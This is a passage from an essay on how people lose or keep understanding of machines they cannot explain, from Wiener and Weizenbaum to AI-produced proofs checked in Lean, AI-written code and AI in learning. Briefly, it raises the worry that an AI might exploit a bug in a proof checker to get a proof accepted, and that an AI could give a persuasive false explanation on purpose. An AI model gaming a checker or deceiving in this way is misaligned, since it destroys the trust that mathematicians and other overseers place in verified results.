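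Wiener's main example was IBM's checkers program, which adjusted its strategy by studying past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that such methods take away the designer's "effective understanding" of how the machine reaches many of its decisions. He compared the operators of a fast machine to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they get no information about where their limbs are. Similarly, people may have a working off switch and not know until too late that they should use it. For example, the owner of an automated bottle factory could go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

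On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, with computers doing much of the trading. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation, which fits Wiener's argument. But the worst of the fall ended after an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. The exchange had written the rule beforehand, and nobody had to understand the crash for it to work. Deciding in advance when a machine must stop can therefore reduce Wiener's problem, although somebody has to guess roughly what trouble will look like.

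Wiener advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. He expected that people would still need to think for themselves. In a passage from his last book, quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he predicts "an ever more demanding struggle against the limitations of our intelligence" rather than a hammock in which robot slaves wait on everybody.

By 1972 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought that Wiener's prediction had come true, for a more ordinary reason. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) describes huge programs that teams of programmers had patched together over many years. By the time anyone used the programs, most of the original programmers had left, and no individual or small team could understand the programs any longer. His examples included Pentagon war games and the systems that selected targets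 in Vietnam.

Weizenbaum concluded that people were making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that they couldn't change these rules because any substantial alteration to a program nobody understands is likely to break it. Users hated the operating systems of some large computers but depended on them too much to give them up. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, he also describes programmers who write useful programs but never document them. Such a programmer is like a bank employee who does little work but is the only one who knows the combination to the safe.

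Weizenbaum accepted complex programs if they rested on explicit theories, which is why he admired Dendral, which contained more knowledge of chemistry than many chemists had, and Mathlab, its counterpart in applied mathematics. Unless Mathlab had a bug, anyone who disagreed with its answer was disagreeing with a piece of mathematics, and could look it up. A patchwork program had no such theory to dispute. When Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and decide that the author was wrong.

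He was too pessimistic about change. Before the year 2000, organisations worldwide had to find and repair old programs that stored years as two digits, often after the original programmers had retired. The work cost hundreds of billions of dollars but mostly succeeded, which suggests that such programs are probably very expensive to change rather than "immune to change". Responsibility also doesn't have to disappear along with understanding, as he feared it would. In many countries, a manufacturer is liable for a dangerous kettle even if nobody at the company understands the fault, which gives the company a reason to find out. Governments can make similar rules for software, but a defence ministry is unlikely to apply them to itself.

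### Answers without explanations

Weizenbaum's programs once had authors who understood their parts. Machine learning can produce a useful system that nobody has ever understood in that way. In 2019 the law professor Jonathan Zittrain named the resulting ignorance "intellectual debt", by analogy with the "technical debt" that programmers take on when they use a quick fix and put off doing the job properly. People incur intellectual debt when they find that something works, such as the drug modafinil, one of his examples, and leave the reason for later.

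Intellectual debt can be sensible, and Zittrain doesn't suggest withholding useful drugs until scientists have explained them. He expects machine learning to increase the total debt, which worries him for three reasons. A system without a theory behind it can fail in ways nobody knows to look for. Universities may put less effort into theory if prediction is easier. And unexplained systems will interact, so together they may behave in ways nobody would expect from studying each one alone.

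He illustrates the last worry with a textbook about flies, which two Amazon booksellers were pricing with simple programs in 2011. One repeatedly charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged about 1.2706 times the first one's. Each rule made some sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round, usually once a day. At that rate a $50 book passes $1 million in six weeks, and this one reached nearly $24 million before someone noticed.

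No machine learning was involved, and the biologist Michael Eisen explained the prices by watching them for a few days and doing some multiplication. The case therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that people can understand every part of a system and still fail to predict what the whole will do. Eisen's method would have been much harder to use if nobody had understood the parts.

John Danaher also expects people to develop false beliefs about systems they can't understand. In *Escaping Skinner's Box*, a 2019 talk, he compares them to the pigeons in a 1948 experiment by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner fed hungry pigeons at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six out of eight developed a habit, such as turning anticlockwise or pushing their heads into a corner, as if it made the food arrive. Danaher thinks AI could produce a new era of "techno-superstition", in which people perform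 rituals to influence systems they neither understand nor control.

People who post at a particular minute because they believe a social network's algorithm promotes posts made then may be one example of such superstition. But the pigeon experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. When John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated it in 1971, different pigeons mostly did the same things, which looked more like natural behaviour around food than private superstitions. People can also compare experiences and run tests, as the social network's advertisers do all the time. Danaher's argument is strongest where they can't, for instance when someone gets a single decision on a mortgage and never learns what would have changed it.

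Superstition is still a useful addition, because Weber assumed that people who didn't understand a streetcar would at least know that somebody did. Forster's characters had stopped believing even that and prayed to the Machine. Sean Trott, in *The scientific vocation in a disenchanted world*, wonders whether AI could be a "re-enchantment" of the world or just another step in its mechanisation. The answer, on Weber's definition, depends on whether people still think they could find out how AI works.

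Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, doubted that people could understand a world shaped by AI. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 article for The Atlantic, he described hearing about AlphaGo at a conference and worrying that humanity might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. He feared that AI would reach correct conclusions without being able to explain them, and that people would stop relying on their own reasoning. He argued that the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas that a new technology, printing, helped to spread, whereas AI is a powerful technology that still lacks a guiding philosophy.

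That contrast is too simple. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of its efficiency in 1824. For more than a century, engineers improved the Enlightenment's most important machine without that theory, and the engine's success was one reason physicists wanted one. Kissinger's real concern is that this time the theory might never come, or might be too difficult for people to understand.

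### Deutsch's argument

The physicist David Deutsch argues that no theory is too difficult for people to understand. His two arguments address different ways people could lose their understanding of the world.

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), David Deutsch argues that one person could understand everything that anybody understands. Nobody can memorise all known facts, but understanding comes from explanations, and better explanations replace many separate rules. A medieval builder had a rule of thumb for each kind of arch or wall, while a modern engineer can work out the strength of all of them from the same few principles. Deutsch therefore expects it to become easier for one person to understand the important part of knowledge, even as the total grows.

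This argument is more convincing for physics than for power grids. The principles of electricity fit into one textbook, but the 2003 blackout depended on the height of certain trees in Ohio and a bug in one company's software. No deeper theory makes those details unnecessary. A person could understand in general terms why grids collapse and still be unable to predict a particular blackout.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch makes the more ambitious claim that people are universal explainers, meaning that a human being can explain anything that can be explained at all. He starts from a result in computer science that a simple general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can carry out any calculation that a more advanced one can. A person with pencil and paper can also follow the steps of any program. He concludes that a superior mind might be faster and remember more,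 but that people could make up the difference with their own computers and understand any explanation it could.

One objection is that following the steps of a program isn't the same as understanding it. Someone could carry out a translation program by hand without knowing either language. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his example of a man following rules for Chinese characters. Deutsch agrees that understanding takes more than following steps. He thinks people also have a general ability to create explanations, and that a mind either has this ability in full, and can explain anything, or lacks it. The computer science doesn't prove that, and he supports it mostly with the success of science so far. Nobody has shown that a topic is permanently beyond scientists, but it is hard to see how they would recognise one.

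Even if Deutsch is right, time remains a problem. Somebody who reads a page every two minutes, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, gets through 60,000 pages a year and 2.4 million in a forty-year career. A person might be able to understand every part of a longer explanation and still never finish reading it. People could divide it up, as Hardwig's physicists did, or hope that someone finds a shorter version. Deutsch's argument gives a good reason to keep looking, but it is about what people could understand eventually. Wiener was worried in 1960 even though he granted that point.

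### What general AI would add

Much of this loss of understanding happened without AI. Passengers in 1917 didn't know how their vehicles worked, programmers no longer understood their own programs by 1972, and doctors have always prescribed drugs whose effects they couldn't explain. General AI might only produce more of the same, but it would change one condition that has kept most of this ignorance harmless: somebody earns a living by knowing what everyone else doesn't.

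The streetcar company pays an engineer because it needs one. If AI could design, run and repair streetcars more cheaply, the company would have no commercial reason to employ a person who understood them, and students would lose the practical reason Russell gave for learning. As experts retired without successors, knowledge that people once divided among themselves would exist only in books and machines.

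Hobbyists would preserve some of this understanding. British enthusiasts finished building a new main-line steam locomotive, Tornado, in 2008, forty years after railways had stopped needing them for ordinary service. They managed this partly because earlier engineers had left drawings meant for other engineers to read. Hobbyists might have a much harder time with a machine that an AI had designed for other AI systems to maintain. They would also choose machines that interested them, so knowledge of less appealing ones, such as sewage pumps, would be less likely to survive.

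Science could change in a similar way. Ted Chiang's 2000 short story in Nature imagines that people with enhanced minds have taken over research and communicate in a form that ordinary humans can't follow. Human scientists no longer make original discoveries and spend their careers interpreting the others' results. The narrator insists that this work is still worthwhile, partly because people may find uses that the enhanced minds overlooked. These scientists would be like people trying to understand Weber's streetcar when nobody who built it is obliged to answer their questions.

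General AI could also make people understand far more. Explaining is an intellectual task, so a system that can do any such task can explain streetcars or the power grid to anyone, at any hour and at whatever level they can follow. Weber's claim that one could learn anything if one wished would be closer to true than it was in 1917. People would still have to want to learn, though, and most streetcar passengers never wanted to know how streetcars work.

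Whether AI increases the number of inventions nobody can explain depends on whether it speeds up explaining as much as inventing. Suppose companies introduce five unexplained drugs a year, and scientists take an average of 40 years to explain each one. In the long run, there will be 5 × 40 = 200 unexplained drugs. If AI raises the number introduced to 50 a year and explanations still take 40 years, the total will eventually be 2,000. If AI also cuts the time to four years, the total will be 200 again, although people will be using far more drugs. Zittrain's debt would grow only if explaining fell behind, which might well happen if companies can sell the drugs but not the explanations.

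Scientists would also need to tell whether an explanation was true. An explanation simple enough for people to follow may leave out something important, and an AI system could give a persuasive but false one, by mistake or on purpose. Human experts have the same failings, but people can usually ask another expert with different interests. That would be harder if every expert were a copy of the same model.

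People can test an explanation without being able to invent it. Suppose an AI system attributes a new alloy's rust resistance to a particular ingredient. An engineer can predict what will happen with half as much of it, make some and leave it in salt water. If the prediction comes true several times, she has good reason to think she has understood something. This works well for an alloy because she can easily alter it, but it would work badly for a financial system or a national grid, where nobody can change one part just to see what happens.

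## Whether people understand what AI now produces

In mathematics, people can now be certain that an AI system's result is correct without knowing why it is true. Programmers and scientists usually lack that certainty, because they seldom have an exact statement of what a program or a drug is supposed to do. In all three fields, though, people can use a result they don't understand.

### Two proofs from autumn 2026

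Number theorists could use the Riemann hypothesis as soon as they trusted the proof. In 1901 Helge von Koch showed that, if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below a large number gets roughly the first half of the digits right. Many later papers also assume the hypothesis, and their conclusions are now theorems.

Trust came within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks on Alpöge's 17 million lines of code:

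| Question | What mathematicians did |
|---|---|
| Does the code state the real Riemann hypothesis? | They used a statement that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library |
| Does the code run? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with the one in Mathlib |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's own checker accepted the proof, and so did several others that people had written separately |

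The last check needed several programs because any one of them might have a bug. AI models had become very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and some people wondered whether an AI system might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has never seen a system try this unless asked to. He built one of the checkers, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

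Understanding the proof is taking much longer. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge's outline of the argument doesn't make sense to experts in the field, one of whom took it seriously only because of the Lean code. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "We don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge has since admitted that he was joking when he said the written version was 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000 pages, which would still take a mathematician well over a year to read.

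Specialists have at least started trying to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

They have had longer to study OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Imagine a map where each region needs a colour, and each rule links two regions so that the colour of one dictates the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, a computer can find it quickly. On some maps, a colouring can obey 99% of the rules, and on others, no colouring can obey more than 1%. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, telling these two kinds of map apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody knows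 a fast method. The same holds for other percentages, however close to 100 and 0.

OpenAI released the proof on 6 October with Lean code. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently nobody had understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what the proof's central device was meant to do, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered through the paper. She concluded that the proof uses a completely new way of encoding answers.

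*What the Machine Invented* (2026), from the same month, isolates this device. The device hides each answer in a longer string of bits and then randomly disturbs the string. The disturbance rarely changes an honest answer, but it forces most of any other strategy into a form simple enough for an existing theorem to handle. So within weeks specialists could say which part of the proof was new and what it was for, but not what would happen if somebody altered it. Moshkovitz suspects that a more natural encoding might also work, and a full understanding would show whether it does.

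### What Lean gives a reader

Lean guarantees that the theorem written in the code follows from the axioms of mathematics, but not that it is the theorem people care about. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so typing the theorem in that form produces a false statement, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

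Lean would never accept a proof of that statement, so people would find the mistake. A mistake that made a theorem too easy to prove would be harder to spot. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose human proof is enormously long. The formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully.

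Readers may also assume too much when a paper comes with Lean code. Buzzard looked at 290 OpenAI theorems with accompanying Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The result is correct, but someone who studies the written proof to find out why may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

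Lean can help a reader understand a proof. A mathematician can delete an assumption, run the code again and see which steps fail. This works best when people have organised the code to be easy to navigate. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that was formalising a theorem about packing spheres when a company produced an AI version first. The team found that the AI's code wasn't worth the trouble of cleaning up, so they threw it away and wrote their own, still with a lot of help from AI.

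De Toffoli and Duede conclude that mathematicians should want proofs that people can grasp and share, partly because ideas from one proof help people prove other things. A bare certificate of the Riemann hypothesis would let mathematicians use the result, but it wouldn't give them the methods that proved it. They also argue that a traditional proof lets a reader check the theorem without trusting anyone else. This reason is weaker, because mathematicians trust each other all the time and anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the Lean check.

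### From the first proof to the right one

Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, calls the work that remains "proof digestion". According to McBurnett, Tao wants mathematicians to care less about who proves a theorem first and more about giving it "its right proof rather than its first proof". Several AI results have already been through part of this process.

One example concerns sums of unit fractions, such as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. An AI-generated paper took four sections to prove its main theorem with an elaborate argument, then proved a later theorem by a much more elementary method. *Optimal bounds for the length and number of unit fraction representations* (2026) shows that the elementary method also proves the main theorem, which the AI-generated paper never mentions. This came to light through asking what the new ideas were, which checking a proof for correctness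 doesn't require.

Another is the Komlós conjecture. It concerns arrows, each no longer than 1, in a space with any number of dimensions. It says that one can reverse some of them so that no coordinate of their sum exceeds a fixed number, however many arrows there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) traces what happened after an AI research agent produced the first proof. A second AI-assisted paper lowered the fixed number from about 7.5 to about 6.9. Bandeira then explained a version without most of the heavy machinery, which mattered only for getting the lowest number. Karingula and Lovett found an even more elementary proof.

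People also substantially improved OpenAI's May result on an Erdős conjecture within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). These cases show that digestion can be quick, but mathematicians may have started with the results that looked easiest. Others may be much harder to digest, as the four-colour theorem has been. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Other mathematicians later cut the number to 633. People understand the strategy well, but after fifty years nobody has found a proof that a person could reasonably check by hand.

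Mathematicians didn't always understand human proofs either. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours checking every step of a new proof by Johan Håstad. When he began presenting it, his supervisor asked for the intuition instead, and he had none. He understood the theorem only years later, when he helped write a different proof of it. Fortnow knew that Håstad's proof was correct in much the same way that mathematicians now know the Riemann proof is. But he could have asked Håstad to explain the idea, whereas even Alpöge may not be able to explain all of his own proof.

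AI can partly fill this gap. Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of the Unique Games proof and got one. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) wonders why OpenAI didn't do the same before publishing. He expects people to produce enlightening accounts of the new proofs, but says it will take time.

### Code that nobody wrote by hand

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that programmers know things about a program that its text doesn't contain, including why each part is the way it is and how to change it sensibly. He described a team that took over a compiler, a program that translates code, with full documentation and advice from its original developers. The new team still proposed additions that ignored what the design could already do and would have spoiled its structure. If Naur was right, engineers who get working code from AI may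 never acquire this knowledge, even if they read every line.

Few studies directly measure how well engineers understand the AI-written code they approve. There is more evidence on what review catches. METR asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests. Some didn't do the job properly, and others worked but were badly written. Today's models are much better, so the proportion has probably fallen, but tests still cover only the cases somebody thought of.

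Reviewers miss things too. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft before AI wrote much code. Programmers and managers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only about one in seven review comments was about a defect. Reviewers' hardest task was understanding what a change was for, even though they could usually ask the colleague who wrote it.

*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports that AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, but that developers there still had to check it line by line this summer because it too often invented something that didn't work. Other programmers seem less careful. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 96% didn't fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

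AI can also make software easier to understand. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, 42% were using Claude every day to help them understand existing code. The programmers Weizenbaum described, who inherited huge programs from people who had left, had no such help. But some of Anthropic's staff worried that they would lose the skills they needed to supervise Claude.

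### Science that predicts without explaining

Biologists use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, even though nobody can fully explain its results. They can compare a prediction with a laboratory measurement, and the system estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. The prediction doesn't show how a chain of amino acids folds into that shape, but it may help biologists understand other things, such as how a drug attaches to the protein.

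The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett worry that scientists will stop noticing what they don't understand, and so will produce more research while understanding less. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Nature, 2024), they describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do because an AI system predicts it well. They may think they are considering every possible hypothesis, rather than only those that AI can test. And they may think an AI system is objective, when its output reflects its training data and its makers.

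The first illusion extends Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people overestimate how well they understand zips and toilets. Messeri and Crockett did not test whether it affects scientists who use AI, and experts who check predictions for a living may be harder to fool. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of narrowing. In their analysis of about 41 million papers, scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Ambitious scientists may simply have adopted AI sooner, and a narrower range of topics doesn't show that anyone understood those topics less.

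Mario Krenn and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, ask how anyone could tell whether AI had provided understanding. They start from a philosophical criterion that scientists understand a theory when they can recognise its typical consequences without doing the exact calculations. AI can help scientists reach this understanding by revealing things they couldn't otherwise observe, or by producing surprising results that inspire new ideas. Krenn had experienced the second kind of help himself when a program called Melvin designed a quantum optics experiment that puzzled his team. They worked out why the experiment succeeded, and in doing so found a new general method for entangling particles.

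Krenn and colleagues also propose a test for whether an AI system has understanding of its own. A human or AI teacher explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better across a variety of situations, the teacher has understood the theory and passed it on. In 2022 they knew of no AI system that had done this. The test has the advantage of requiring more than a correct answer, since a student who had only memorised the theory would fail when the referee changed the situation. But it needs a referee who already understands the subject, so nobody could yet run it on the Riemann proof.

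In Ted Chiang's story about enhanced minds, *Catching crumbs from the table*, science has no such referees. Some of its human scientists take apart the enhanced minds' devices to learn the principles behind them, not to make rival products. The people extracting new devices from OpenAI's papers are doing much the same. Chiang assumes that the most advanced science loses too much when translated into human language, but the AI proofs that mathematicians have digested so far were badly written rather than untranslatable. The Riemann proof will be a harder test.

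### Learning with AI

Understanding also depends on what people do while AI is helping them. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised trial for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had to write two short programs using a Python library they didn't know, and half could ask an AI assistant for help. On a quiz afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the biggest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the programs about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

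Some people in the AI group learned a lot. Those who only asked the assistant about concepts averaged about 65% on the quiz and were among the fastest, while those who let it write everything averaged under 40%. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been better programmers to begin with. The trial lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, so it can't show what happens over a career.

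*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment, with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school over four maths lessons. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot that ran on GPT-4, another with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. In an exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot group did 17% worse than the group that had practised without AI, and the hinting group did about as well as the group without AI.

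The students with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, an illusion of the kind Messeri and Crockett describe. GPT-4 got only about half of the problems right, so a current model would probably raise practice scores further. It might not improve exam results, because a student who can copy a correct answer has even less reason to think the problem through.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) attracted far more publicity, but its evidence is weaker. At MIT, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. ChatGPT users also showed weaker connections between brain regions. Only 18 people returned for the final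 session, in which they switched methods. Milos Stankovic and colleagues criticised the study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and its inconsistent reporting of results. Weaker connections may just mean that the task was easier. The failure to quote is more informative, although people may remember little of a text they didn't write and still understand its subject.

Other experiments found that AI improved learning. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave each of 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in a class with discussion and group work, and another at home with an AI tutor. Typical learning gains were more than twice as large with the tutor, and most students spent less time on the lesson. Harsh Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave about 1,200 people maths problems and found that those shown AI explanations did better on similar problems later than those shown only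 the correct answers. The benefit was greatest for people who had tried the problems themselves first.

At Harvard and in Turkey, teachers wrote solutions for the AI tutors to work from. Nobody can yet do that for a proof or scientific result that no person understands. The closest experiment comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the game, for ideas that were rare in human play. They gave four grandmasters puzzles based on these ideas, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and then tested them on new puzzles, where all four did better than before. The grandmasters appear to have learned something that no human teacher could have taught them, though with so few players and no comparison group, practice alone might explain some of the improvement.
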